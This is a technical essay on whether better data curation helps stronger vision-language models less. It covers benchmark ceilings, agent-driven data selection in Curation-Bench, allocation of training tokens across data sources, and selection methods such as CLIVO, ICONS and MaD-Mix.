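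Suppose a test has a highest reachable score $U$, below 100 because some of its questions are faulty or unanswerable. If better data close a constant share $s$ of the distance to $U$, a model that starts at $b$ gains

$$g = s\,(U - b)$$

With $U = 85$ and $s = 0.5$, a model that starts at 65 gains 10 pp, one that starts at 75 gains 5 pp and one that starts at 83 gains 1 pp, even though the data are equally useful to all three. Dividing each gain by the remaining error still makes the data look less useful to stronger models if error is measured from 100, because the shares of error removed are then 29%, 20% and 6%.

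Something like this may have happened on ChartQA. The best score among the 13 models that DatologyAI tested, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, was 84.0. The share of the remaining gap that curation closed depends on where the ceiling is:

| Assumed highest score on ChartQA | 1B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 13% | 14% |
| 90 | 36% | 25% | 30% |
| 85 | 50% | 46% | 72% |

The benefit falls by more than a third between 1 and 4 billion parameters if the ceiling is 100, but rises if the ceiling is 85. The last row is fragile because the 4-billion-parameter baseline would be only 3.6 points below the ceiling. If a gain fades on one benchmark, developers should check a harder test of the same skill before concluding that the data have stopped helping.

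Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, measured how much room several benchmarks leave. They ran 26 InternVL and Qwen-VL models, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice benchmarks of high-resolution images, and resized the images to between 224 pixels and 8K. They then followed each question across the sizes and resolutions within a model series, which gave 19,890 trajectories:

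- 20.0% were easy, with average accuracy above 90%.
- 49.4% responded to scale, with average accuracy between 20% and 90%.
- 30.7% stayed below 20%.

From the least to the most compute, the probability that a model gave to the correct option rose by 0.239 on the middle group of questions and by 0.014 on the last group. If better data also helped only the middle group, an improvement of 10 percentage points on those questions would raise the overall score by about 5 points.

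Zhao and colleagues also fitted a formula with the same form as the standard scaling law, but with error in place of loss and the number of image tokens the language model receives in place of training tokens. Its constant term is the error that would remain at unlimited size and resolution. This term averaged 0.073 for perception tasks and 0.155 for reasoning tasks, but the median was near zero for both, so a minority of tasks account for most of the difference. The constant term was 0.78 for questions that require reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes, and almost zero for most groups of text-reading questions.

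Such a floor limits the gains from size and resolution but not from data, because Zhao and colleagues took each model as its developers had trained it. Every model in a series may get a question wrong because the reference answer is wrong, or because none of them saw suitable training examples. DatologyAI's grounding results are a clear case of missing examples. The three baseline models all scored around 30, and different data more than doubled the score at every size. From the baseline scores alone, someone might have concluded that the tests were too hard. If the questions are sound, skills that don't improve with size may be the most promising places to look for a gain from data.

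### Better pretrained checkpoints

The cleanest way to study pretraining quality is to apply one method of choosing data to both weak and strong models. Curation-Bench, the benchmark introduced in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, comes close. It fixes the model, the training recipe and eight tests. An AI coding agent chooses 10,000 examples from a larger pool of instruction data, and the benchmark fine-tunes the model on them and returns the scores. The agent then revises its choice, usually ten times. The main reported result is the best score from the session.

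The benchmark uses four starting models. LLaVA-1.5-7B, taken before its instruction tuning, is the weakest of those in the table below although it has the most parameters. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM-2.2B are pretrained but not yet instruction-tuned, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B has already been through instruction tuning. Agents beat random selection on all four. For three of them, the scores with the agent Claude Code were:

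| Starting model | Pool | Random 10,000 | Agent's 10,000 | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-665K | 31.9 | 33.7 | +1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vision-Flan | 31.8 | 32.2 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-665K | 48.1 | 48.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-665K | 63.1 | 63.5 | +0.4 |

On the LLaVA-665K pool, the Qwen models gained less than a quarter as much as LLaVA. But LLaVA, the weaker model, also gained only 0.4 pp when the agent chose from Vision-Flan (second row), a collection that people annotated by hand for 191 kinds of task. Changing the pool reduced the gain as much as changing the model did, which weakens the case that gains shrink as the base model improves.

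A gain of 0.4 pp is also hard to tell from luck. Scores from random selections for LLaVA had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the best of ten selections scored 32.5 against an average of 31.9. An agent that keeps the best of ten attempts would gain about 0.5 pp on average from this much variation alone. The Qwen gains may therefore reflect little or no real improvement. The 1.8 pp gain on LLaVA is too large to be luck alone, though luck probably accounts for part of it.

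The agents' methods may matter too. When free to choose their own approach, they mostly adjusted the shares of the pool's sources, for example by dropping text-only conversations and adding questions about text in images. When the researchers required each attempt to adapt a published method, one agent found a better rule, which was to choose examples on which the model had a high loss but discard those with the very highest loss as probable noise. This raised LLaVA to 34.9, above the 34.1 and 34.5 that two published selection methods reached with 100,000 examples. Because an example that is hard for LLaVA may be easy for Qwen2.5-VL, a strong model needs its own selection. The experiments don't show how much this rule would improve a Qwen model.

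The instruction data may be too weak for strong models. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* reports that the pretrained Qwen2-VL-7B, when fine-tuned on LLaVA's public instruction data, scored slightly lower on both general benchmarks and fine-grained recognition than the chat version that Alibaba tuned on 2 million in-house examples. So two very different instruction sets made only a small difference on a strong checkpoint. Earlier choices mattered far more. The researchers started with an older language model and a CLIP encoder, and raised fine-grained accuracy from 52.8% to 73.4% by changing both and the training settings. The chat version reached 87.9%, and they attribute most of the remaining gap to Qwen2-VL's pretraining data.

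There is some evidence in the other direction. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) describes a method that scores each instruction example, and each token of its answer, by how much information the image contributes, then trains only on those above a threshold, keeping the top 70% of examples with images. The researchers tested it on LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, which had the same amount of instruction data but 1.2 million captioned images for alignment instead of 558,000. ShareGPT4V was the stronger model before selection and still improved with it, most clearly on tests of visual understanding. But better alignment is a much smaller step than the one from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, so this shows only that a modest improvement in the base model doesn't erase the gain.

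All of these experiments change the instruction-tuning stage. A strong checkpoint has already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens or more, and 10,000 examples can't change much of what it has learned. Small gains from better instruction-tuning data therefore don't give us reason to expect that better pretraining data would also help strong models less.

### Size and speed of learning

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Reward, Different Skills* that a better data mixture still produced large gains in models that were already instruction-tuned. They continued training Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes five answers to each question and training favours those that a program marks as correct and properly formatted.

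They built a set of coordinate plots with labeled points and asked questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. The model has to find the right point before it can read off the value. They then mixed these plots with ordinary visual reasoning questions from a public set called ViRL39K. Each run used the same 7-billion-parameter model, reward and budget of 7,200 prompts, and they tested the models on plots with 20 points, more than any in training. The untrained model got 47% right:

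| Share of constructed plots | Change in accuracy (pp) |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| One third | +27.5 |
| All | +33.0 |

A two-thirds share did no better than one third. The one-third mixture also scored 51.9% on held-out ViRL39K questions, against 50.9% for the untrained model. Training only on constructed plots lowered that score to 41.9%, and only on ordinary questions raised it to 54.8%. Each setting had a single run, but the differences in the table are far larger than the variation Ye and colleagues saw between seeds in similar runs.

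They also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the constructed plots. On plots as dense as those in training, it needed 30 steps to reach about the same accuracy as the 7-billion-parameter model reached in 10 (86.5% against 87.0% at one density, 73.0% against 76.0% at the other). Each step takes less compute on the smaller model, so the total compute was roughly similar. On the 20-point plots, the smaller model was still well behind, with 54.5% after 30 steps against the larger model's 67.5% after 10. On a separate test of locating named points, the 30-step gain was 13.0 pp for the smaller model and 16.2 pp for the larger. Comparing the models at the same step therefore makes the larger one seem to benefit more from the data, when part of the difference is that it learns faster.

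With ordinary data, larger models may get less of their improvement from the images. Ye and colleagues trained models on geometry problems with every training image replaced by a grey canvas, then tested them with real images. The 3-billion-parameter model gained about 52% as much as it did when trained with the images, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained about 78% as much. On the constructed plots, which can't be solved without the image, training without images gave the 7-billion-parameter model almost none of the gain it made with them. More images may therefore help a strong model less and less if it can answer the questions without them, while data that require the image keep their value.

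### Longer training

Whether better data keeps its advantage in longer training depends on how much of it there is. In the CLIP experiments of Goyal and colleagues, strict filtering stopped helping once the model had trained on the few remaining pairs many times. Xie and colleagues' better mixture kept a lead of 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points as the training budget grew fourfold.

Curation-Bench shows a third pattern, in which the gain shrinks as the selection grows. When the agent Codex selected training data for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gain over an average random selection was 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples, 0.7 for 20,000 and 0.6 for 50,000. Training on the full pool of 665,000 examples scored 37.1, well above any of the selections. The gain shrinks because a larger random sample already contains more of the useful examples, and it must reach zero when the selection includes the whole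 pool. Repetition can't be the cause, because each model saw each example once. This shrinkage comes from the limited pool and would not apply to a team that can keep producing new data.

Long training on a narrow mixture can also damage skills that the mixture leaves out. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model twice on geometry problems, for 400 steps each time. Accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. Accuracy on pairs of plots that require locating a named point, which tests grounding, fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

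Training scores are also a poor guide to when a model has finished learning from its data. On the constructed plots, the training reward passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on denser held-out plots kept rising until step 75.

### The Qwen-VL token counts

Successive generations of Qwen-VL combine all three kinds of improvement, so it is hard to interpret the drop in token counts that Zou and colleagues pointed out, from 4.1 trillion for Qwen2.5-VL to about 2.2 trillion for Qwen3-VL. The developers' own reports show how little we can conclude from these counts.

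The totals don't measure the same thing. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) gives 600 billion tokens for the first pretraining phase and 800 billion for the second, or 1.4 trillion in all, counting both image and text tokens. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 1.2 trillion for the same model. The 2.2 trillion for Qwen3-VL is the sum of four stages, of 67 billion, about 1 trillion, about 1 trillion and 100 billion tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that the last three stages include text-only data, which makes up a larger share of the second trillion than of the first, so the number of multimodal tokens is lower than 2.2 trillion.

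The models also differ in much more than their data. The team trained Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder from scratch, but for Qwen3-VL they took an existing encoder, SigLIP-2, and trained it further. Qwen3-VL also feeds image features into several layers of the language model, weights text and multimodal examples differently in the loss, and received more compute after pretraining, including reinforcement learning and training on the outputs of stronger models.

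The team also changed the data by using a version of Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite web captions, finding and adding examples of rare kinds of images, and extending text recognition to 29 more languages. Some of what Qwen2.5-VL learned from its 4.1 trillion tokens therefore reached Qwen3-VL through the rewritten captions and transcriptions, but Qwen3-VL's count of 2.2 trillion tokens doesn't include that earlier training. Better data may have made up for the drop in tokens, but so may better architecture and later training.

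The counts for a later model don't continue this decline. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a main pretraining stage of about 4 trillion tokens for a model that also processes sound. Nearly half of those tokens are audio and only 0.95 trillion are images. Training started from Qwen3.5's vision encoder.

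## Should data be chosen for target tasks or scaled evenly?

Choosing data for target tasks helps when a few tasks matter much more than the rest, but gains little when a developer cares about every task equally. In *CLIVO*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected 100,000 instruction examples from a pool of 8 million. Their selection beat a random sample of the same size by 3.7 percentage points when they targeted general image questions, but by only 1.5 points when they targeted the average of all seven benchmarks. Seven of the eleven other selection methods they tested did no better than the random sample.

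The alternative to target-aware selection is uniform scaling, which adds data without changing the mixture. Random sampling is a small-scale version of this, because it keeps the pool's proportions.

### The allocation problem

Suppose a developer has $T$ tokens to divide among several data sources, with $n_i$ tokens going to source $i$. Let $e_j$ be the error on task $j$ and $w_j$ the weight that the developer puts on that task. The problem is

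$$\min_{n_1,\dots,n_S}\ \sum_j w_j\, e_j(n_1,\dots,n_S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = T$$

At the best split, every source in use has the same weighted marginal return:

$$-\sum_j w_j \frac{\partial e_j}{\partial n_i} = \lambda \quad\text{for every source with } n_i > 0$$

At the best split of training tokens, every source that is used and still has fresh examples has the same return $\lambda$, the drop in total error per added token. If one had a higher return than another, moving some tokens to it would lower the total error. A source that gets no tokens has a return of at most $\lambda$, even on its first token. A source that has run out of fresh examples can have a return above $\lambda$, which makes it the one worth collecting more of.

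As an illustration, take 30 billion tokens and two sources, each of which teaches only its own task. With $n$ in billions of tokens, the error on task A is $40\,n^{-0.3}$ and the error on task B is $40\,n^{-0.1}$, so A improves much faster with data. For equal weights the rule gives

$$12\,n_A^{-1.3} = 4\,n_B^{-1.1}, \qquad n_A + n_B = 30$$

The solution is about 18.45 billion tokens for A and 11.55 billion for B. A gets 60% more data than B, but the summed error is only half a per cent lower than with an even split (48.00 versus 48.26). At the even split, another billion tokens would lower the error by 0.36 on A and 0.20 on B, but this gap soon closes as tokens move from B to A, because A's return falls and B's rises.

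With unequal weights the gain is much larger. The weights in the table sum to 2, so that the rows are on the same scale:

| Weight on A and B | Best split (billions) | Weighted error, even split | Weighted error, best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 18.45 and 11.55 | 48.26 | 48.00 | 0.26 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 27.5 and 2.5 | 38.05 | 33.94 | 4.12 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 6.3 and 23.7 | 58.47 | 57.07 | 1.40 |

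Data selection is worth about 16 times as much when A matters most as when A and B matter equally, but selecting for A raises the error on B from 30.5 to 36.5. Selection is worth less when B matters most, because B improves slowly with more data, whatever its source.

The example leaves out transfer. Suppose each token from source A also counted as half a token from source B for task B, so that B's error became $40\,(n_B + 0.5\,n_A)^{-0.1}$. With equal task weights, the best plan would then be to take all 30 billion tokens from source A, for a summed error of 44.9. Keeping the split of 18.45 and 11.55 billion, which ignores transfer, would give 46.2. Sources can also interfere with other tasks, and one that harms a heavily weighted task may deserve no tokens. Similarity between tasks is a poor guide to which ones help each other, so transfer has to be measured.

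In practice, developers don't know the error curves. The selection methods below differ mainly in how they estimate marginal returns without training a model for every possible split.

### Scoring single examples by their influence

ICONS, a 2024 method whose name is short for Influence CONsensus, estimates the return from each example. It starts from a few reference examples for every target task. Training on an example $z$ moves the model's parameters a small step $\eta$ against the gradient $g_z$ of its loss, and the loss on a reference example $z'$ then changes by approximately

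$$\Delta \ell(z') \approx -\eta\, \langle g_{z'}, g_z\rangle$$

An example is therefore helpful if its gradient points the same way as those of the reference examples. ICONS computes this score for every example on every task, gives a vote to each task's highest-scoring examples, and keeps the examples with the most votes. This favours examples that are useful for several tasks over those that are extremely useful for one.

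The gains from ICONS over random sampling are modest. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on 20% of its instruction data, as reaching 98.1% of the full-data score with ICONS and 96.1% with random sampling. On the 8-million pool, Wang and colleagues measured 67.65 for ICONS, from a single run, and 66.99 for random sampling.

A likely reason is that an example's score doesn't fall when similar examples have already been selected. If 5,000 chart questions all have gradients that suit the target, ICONS scores them all highly, even though the model would learn little from the rest after the first thousand. When Wang and colleagues fixed the number of examples from each kind of content and used ICONS only to rank examples within each kind, the average rose from 67.65 to 69.59.

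Li and colleagues use influence scores too, but divide the budget first. They record how a very small VLM, SmolVLM-256M, learns the 162 subtasks of a benchmark called MMT-Bench, and group subtasks that pull the parameters in similar directions. This gives three groups, which they interpret as structural grounding (how things are arranged and related), perceptual recognition, and symbolic reasoning. Each training example goes to the group or groups it influences most. Groups with larger gradients get more of the budget, and the examples with the most influence fill each group's quota. Training on 5% of the data with different splits gave these scores, as a percentage of the full-data score:

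| Structural grounding | Perceptual recognition | Symbolic reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 90.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 92.9 |
| 48% | 26% | 25% | 104.8 |
| 24% | 52% | 25% | 97.6 |
| 24% | 26% | 50% | 102.2 |
| 32% | 35% | 33% | 107.1 |
| Random sample | | | 96.4 |

A near-even split did best on this broad average, and putting the whole budget on one group did worse than random sampling. This is roughly what the allocation rule predicts for equally weighted tasks with similar returns. The exact numbers are uncertain, though, because presenting the three groups in a different order moved the score between 92.6 and 107.1, more than most changes in the shares did. On a 2.2-billion-parameter SmolVLM, the method scored 89.0 against 84.1 for random sampling, but the selected 5% did not match the full data.

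### Learning the shares of 100 clusters

Wang and colleagues allocate the budget among groups of similar examples. CLIVO works in five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each of the 8 million examples into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into 100 clusters.
2. The researchers train one "expert" per cluster, by giving copies of the same 7-billion-parameter base model eleven updates on that cluster alone.
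3. They train 128 trial models on different mixtures of the clusters and score each on the target benchmarks.
4. They imitate each mixture by averaging the experts' parameters, and look for validation examples on which the averaged model's loss best tracks the trial models' real scores. They keep 64 of these and fit a weight to each.
5. They adjust all 100 shares by gradient descent to lower the weighted loss, then fill each cluster's quota with a random draw.

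The averaging in step 4 saves a great deal of training. If $\theta_0$ is the base model, $\theta_k$ the expert for cluster $k$ and $h_k$ that cluster's share, the stand-in for a model trained on the mixture is

$$\tilde\theta(h) = \sum_k h_k\,\theta_k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial h_k} = \big\langle \nabla J(\tilde\theta),\ \theta_k - \theta_0 \big\rangle$$

where $J$ is the weighted validation loss. After one plain gradient step, the average of the experts is exactly the model that a step on the mixture would have produced, and for a few small steps it is close. The derivative on the right, with its sign reversed, is an estimate of cluster $k$'s marginal return. Gradient descent thus moves the shares towards the point where the returns are equal, and one backward pass through the model supplies all 100 of them.

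The averaged models imitated the trained models imperfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between their losses across the 128 mixtures. The fitted objective ranked mixtures not used to fit it with a correlation of 0.71 for general image questions, but only 0.46 for reading text and charts.

The seven benchmarks cover general image questions, parsing (text and charts) and knowledge (text-only exam questions). Wang and colleagues searched for one mixture per group and a further one for the average of all seven benchmarks. Their scores on the individual benchmarks show how well the all-purpose mixture did on each group:

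| Benchmarks | Random 100,000 | Mixture for all seven benchmarks | Mixture for this group | All 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 63.57 | 65.76 | 67.28 | 69.23 |
| Parsing | 77.73 | 78.97 | 79.64 | 80.87 |
| Knowledge | 60.05 | 60.84 | 61.76 | 63.81 |

The all-purpose mixture gained 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points over random sampling, and choosing data for one group of tasks added another 0.7 to 1.5 points. This targeting accounted for about 40% of the total gain on general questions and more than half on knowledge. The final runs varied by up to 0.6 points between seeds, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

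Much of the benefit came from trial and error. The best of the 128 trial mixtures scored 66.60 on general questions, achieving over four fifths of the finished method's gain over random sampling. The proportion was about the same for the other targets. The best of 128 runs is partly lucky, so the gradient search probably contributed somewhat more than these figures suggest. In single runs, using 100 adjustable shares instead of 20 improved parsing and knowledge by less than half a point and slightly hurt general questions.

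### Searching shares by capability

DecoupleMix also uses trial runs, but over a few broad categories such as OCR, grounding and video. Xie and colleagues try several shares for one category while scaling the others to fit, keep the best one, and move on to the next category, repeating until the shares stop changing. The number of trials therefore grows linearly with the number of categories, whereas testing every combination would make it grow exponentially.

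Within each category they don't measure returns at all. A language model rates 150 samples from each dataset for quality $q_i$ and difficulty $d_i$, and the shares $h_i$ solve

$$\max_h\ \sum_i h_i(\alpha q_i + \beta d_i) - \gamma \sum_i h_i \log h_i$$

with upper and lower limits on each dataset. The last term is the entropy of the shares, which rewards spreading the budget. If no limit applies, the solution is $h_i \propto \exp\big((\alpha q_i + \beta d_i)/\gamma\big)$, so a dataset whose combined rating is higher by $\gamma$ gets 2.7 times as many tokens. The entropy term makes the return on each dataset fall as its share grows, which is the feature that plain influence scores lack. But the returns are a judge's opinion of the data, and the tasks enter only through the category shares.

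The size-proportional baseline of Xie and colleagues is equivalent to random sampling from the pool. In addition to the matched runs against this baseline, they compared three ways of dividing 1 billion tokens within fixed category shares. Dividing by size scored 46.0, dividing by quality rating alone scored 47.1, and using the formula above scored 48.7. More than a third of the formula's 2.7 pp gain over dividing by size came from InfoVQA, a test of reading infographics, where the score rose from 31.5 to 47.1.

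The search over category shares gained 0.5 pp, but copying the published shares of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 gained 0.4 pp, so the search itself added little. The search's whole gain came from PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where the score rose by 7.6 pp. The average across the other 15 benchmarks barely changed.

### Computing weights from embeddings

Xie, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *MaD-Mix*, skip the trial runs. They take five categories of instruction data (general, documents and charts, mathematics, OCR and plain language), run the examples through the partly trained model, and average the internal vectors of each category. They then look for a direction that all the categories share and score each category by how far it extends along that direction. With one type of input, the scores are

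$$S = K(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad h_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the vectors for categories $i$ and $j$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method damps weak patterns. For images and text together they add up one such matrix for each, and a category without images contributes zeros to the image matrix.

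Take three categories with vectors of length 1, two of them similar (inner product 0.8) and the third unrelated to both. With $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 0.64, 0.64 and 0.50, and the shares are 35%, 35% and 30%, so each of the similar categories gets more data than the unrelated one. Under the allocation rule, this is right only if similar categories help each other. Otherwise, the unrelated category may most need its own data. Xie, Tonin and Cevher tested a variant that rewards dissimilarity, but it worked less well.

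The baseline gives every category an equal share. On ten image benchmarks, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 38.0 with equal shares, 38.7 with the shares that LLaVA-OneVision's developers tuned by hand, and 39.2 with the computed shares. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.0 with equal shares, 57.4 with the hand-tuned ones, and 57.7 with the same computed shares. When video was added as a sixth category, the computed shares beat equal shares by 0.8 pp for the smaller model and 1.5 pp for the larger one. Half of the smaller model's gain on images came from MMBench, where the larger model gained almost nothing.

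MaD-Mix calculates the data shares without using a target task, so it can't favour the tasks that a particular developer cares about. Its appeal is that calculating the shares took only 0.6 GPU-hours, compared with 90 and 620 for training the two models.

### Why random samples are hard to beat

*Data Selection for Fine-tuning Vision Language Models via Cross Modal Alignment Trajectories* states in its abstract that no existing method beats random selection at different subset sizes. The paper proposes a competing method, which creates an incentive to state this strongly, but other studies mostly agree that random sampling is a strong baseline.

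In *ScalSelect*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 of 625,000 examples. Random selection kept 95.7% of the full-data performance, selection by length 83.1%, and selection for medium perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model) 81.8%. Three published methods kept between 95.7% and 96.9%. The ScalSelect method uses the parts of the image relevant to the question to select examples that best preserve the main directions of variation in the whole set. It kept 97.9%, closing half the gap between random selection and the full data. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLIVO also closed about half of the corresponding gap.

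Random sampling does well partly because developers build these pools with a range of tasks in mind. LLaVA's instruction set combines sources chosen for questions about scenes, text and image regions, and a random sample roughly preserves that mixture. Selecting examples by length or perplexity changes the mixture, and the new one may not be good. Also, if all tasks count equally and the pool's mixture is reasonable, even the best mixture would do only slightly better, because overall performance changes little near the optimum.

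This defence of random sampling is weaker when nobody chose the pool's proportions. A pool that merges every available dataset holds a lot of whatever is easy to produce, and random sampling keeps that imbalance. The defence is weakest for a narrow target, as Wang and colleagues' gains on general questions show.

Selection can also look better than it is when a study leaves out the random baseline. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL models trained on 100,000 selected examples reached 102% to 104% of the performance they reached with all 625,000, and suggest that stronger models benefit more from informative subsets. But the team shows no results for these models on a random sample of the same size. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA's older data harm a model that has already had better instruction tuning, so training on any smaller subset does less harm. This fits the OCRBench scores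 of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which were 69.1 after training on all the data and 75.4 after training on the selected subset, while Xie and colleagues measured 84.8 for the released model with no further training. The two teams' test procedures may differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 9 to 16 points.

### When the search costs more than it saves

Papers on selection often count only the compute for the final training run. CLIVO's subset is 1.25% of the pool, but finding it required training 100 experts on about 16,600 examples each, plus 128 trial models. If the trial models used the same batch size as the final ones, they processed roughly 50,000 examples each. The experts and trial models together would then have processed about 8 million examples, equal to one pass over the entire pool. The model trained on the whole pool beat the models trained on selected subsets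 on every target, by an average of 2.0 pp.

For a single model, then, it would have been better to train on everything. Wang and colleagues reply that developers can reuse the experts and trial models for new targets on the same base model, and that each new target needs only new benchmark scores and a short search. That helps a company that builds many specialised models from one base. In the researchers' comparison, the gradient search used 27% less compute than a rival search method, but this leaves out the compute used to build the experts and trial models.

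A simple condition shows when a search is worthwhile. Suppose it costs as much compute as training on $S$ tokens, and the better mixture makes each remaining token worth $m$ ordinary ones. With a total budget of $T$, searching is better if

$$m\,(T - S) > T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T > \frac{m}{m-1}\,S$$

Xie and colleagues report about 480 GPU-hours for a run of 10 billion tokens and about 3,500 for all their experiments, so $S$ is at most about 73 billion tokens. Their better mixture was worth roughly a doubling of the data, so $m$ is about 2. The experiments would therefore save more compute than they used in a project of more than about 146 billion tokens. That threshold would be lower if we counted only the runs that the search needed, and it would rise to about 438 billion tokens if $m$ were 1.2. MaD-Mix would easily save compute overall even with a very small gain, because its $S$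 is close to zero.

### When the targets change or the benchmarks mislead

Mixtures for different targets can have almost nothing in common. For general questions, CLIVO gave 73% of the budget to a single cluster of short visual questions and nothing to a cluster of bounding-box coordinates. For knowledge, it gave 59% to one cluster of text-only science and mathematics problems. The two mixtures overlap by about 0.01%, so a company that trained for one target and later needed the other would have chosen almost entirely the wrong data.

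In the two-source example, suppose a team believes that task A should have the weight of 1.8 and splits its tokens accordingly. This gains 4.1 over an even split if the team is right, but loses 10.2 if B should have had that weight. The uneven split is worth choosing only if the team is more than about 71% sure about A.

A team unsure of its target can still minimize its expected error by applying the allocation rule to its average guess of the weights, because total error is linear in the weights. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify copying the pool's proportions. If the team thinks A and B are equally likely to matter, the rule gives the 18.45 and 11.55 split. Even scaling comes close to the rule's allocation when both the guesses and the pool are balanced, but it wastes tokens if the team knows it is building a document reader.

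Tuning to benchmarks is a more serious problem for the case for selection. Wang and colleagues report results on the same benchmarks that guided CLIVO's search. They trained fresh models on the final mixtures, with three seeds each, which guards against a lucky run but not against a mixture that suits the quirks of those three tests. In their cross-checks, only 12 to 16 of the 64 chosen validation examples received any weight on average, so very few questions guide the choice among 8 million examples. They also don't report how well the model for general questions reads charts, or how well the model for knowledge describes a photograph, so we don't know how much specialising hurts performance on other tasks.

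A developer can limit this risk by splitting the benchmarks for each skill into two sets with different question formats, using the first to steer data selection and the second to report results. If the gain is much smaller on the second set, the selection has overfit to the first. A minimum share of the data for every category would also limit the losses on tasks outside the target. In the example, moving 2.5 billion tokens back from A to B would lower the error on B by 2.4 and raise the error on A by 0.4, but the weighted total would get slightly worse because A has a weight of 1.8 and B has a weight of 0.2.

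### Do ratios from small trials carry over?

Xie and colleagues claim that the best data ratios found with 2.5 billion tokens carry over to 10 billion tokens and to a 32-billion-parameter model without retuning. In DataComp-VLM, Farina and colleagues found that the ranking of caption-heavy and instruction-heavy mixtures reversed as scale increased. We can use the allocation rule to tell when to expect each result.

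If every task's error follows $a_j n_j^{-b}$ with the same exponent $b$, and there is no transfer, the best amounts satisfy

$$n_j \propto (w_j a_j)^{1/(1+b)}$$

If the exponents are equal, the best shares don't depend on the budget, so once a developer has found the right mixture, scaling it uniformly is optimal. If the exponents differ, the best shares change with the budget. In the two-source example with equal weights, A should get 70% of 3 billion tokens, 62% of 30 billion and 50% of 486 billion. Above 486 billion, B should get the larger share.

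The drift is slow, and a small error in the shares raises the summed error only slightly. If the developer found the 70% share in a trial at 3 billion tokens and reused it at 30 billion, the summed error would be 48.16. That beats the even split by about 0.1 but misses more than half of the available gain of 0.26. The reused ratio would look like a success in a test that compared it only with a naive baseline.

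Xie and colleagues ran that kind of test, since they never repeated the search at a larger scale. Their larger runs used the whole method, and nobody measured the separate effect of the category shares in those runs. The division within categories probably explains most of the lead that persisted. It is based on ratings of the datasets, which don't depend on the size of the run, so we expect it to carry over better than shares chosen from short trials.

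Xie, Tonin and Cevher reused the shares from the 0.5-billion-parameter model at 7 billion parameters and still beat equal shares, but they also did not compute new shares from the larger model for comparison. Li and colleagues compared small and large models for choosing individual examples. Their 2.2-billion-parameter model reached 95.4% of its full-data score when trained on examples picked by the 256-million-parameter model, and 89.0% when trained on its own picks. This is encouraging for using small models to select data, but a larger model should not do worse with its own choices, so noise may account for much of the difference.

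DataComp-VLM covers a much wider range of budgets, so its result is the safer guide for a large project. A team could check whether the category shares still hold by repeating the search for its two or three largest categories at 10 billion tokens. Six such runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours at the rate Xie and colleagues report, nearly as much as all their experiments together.
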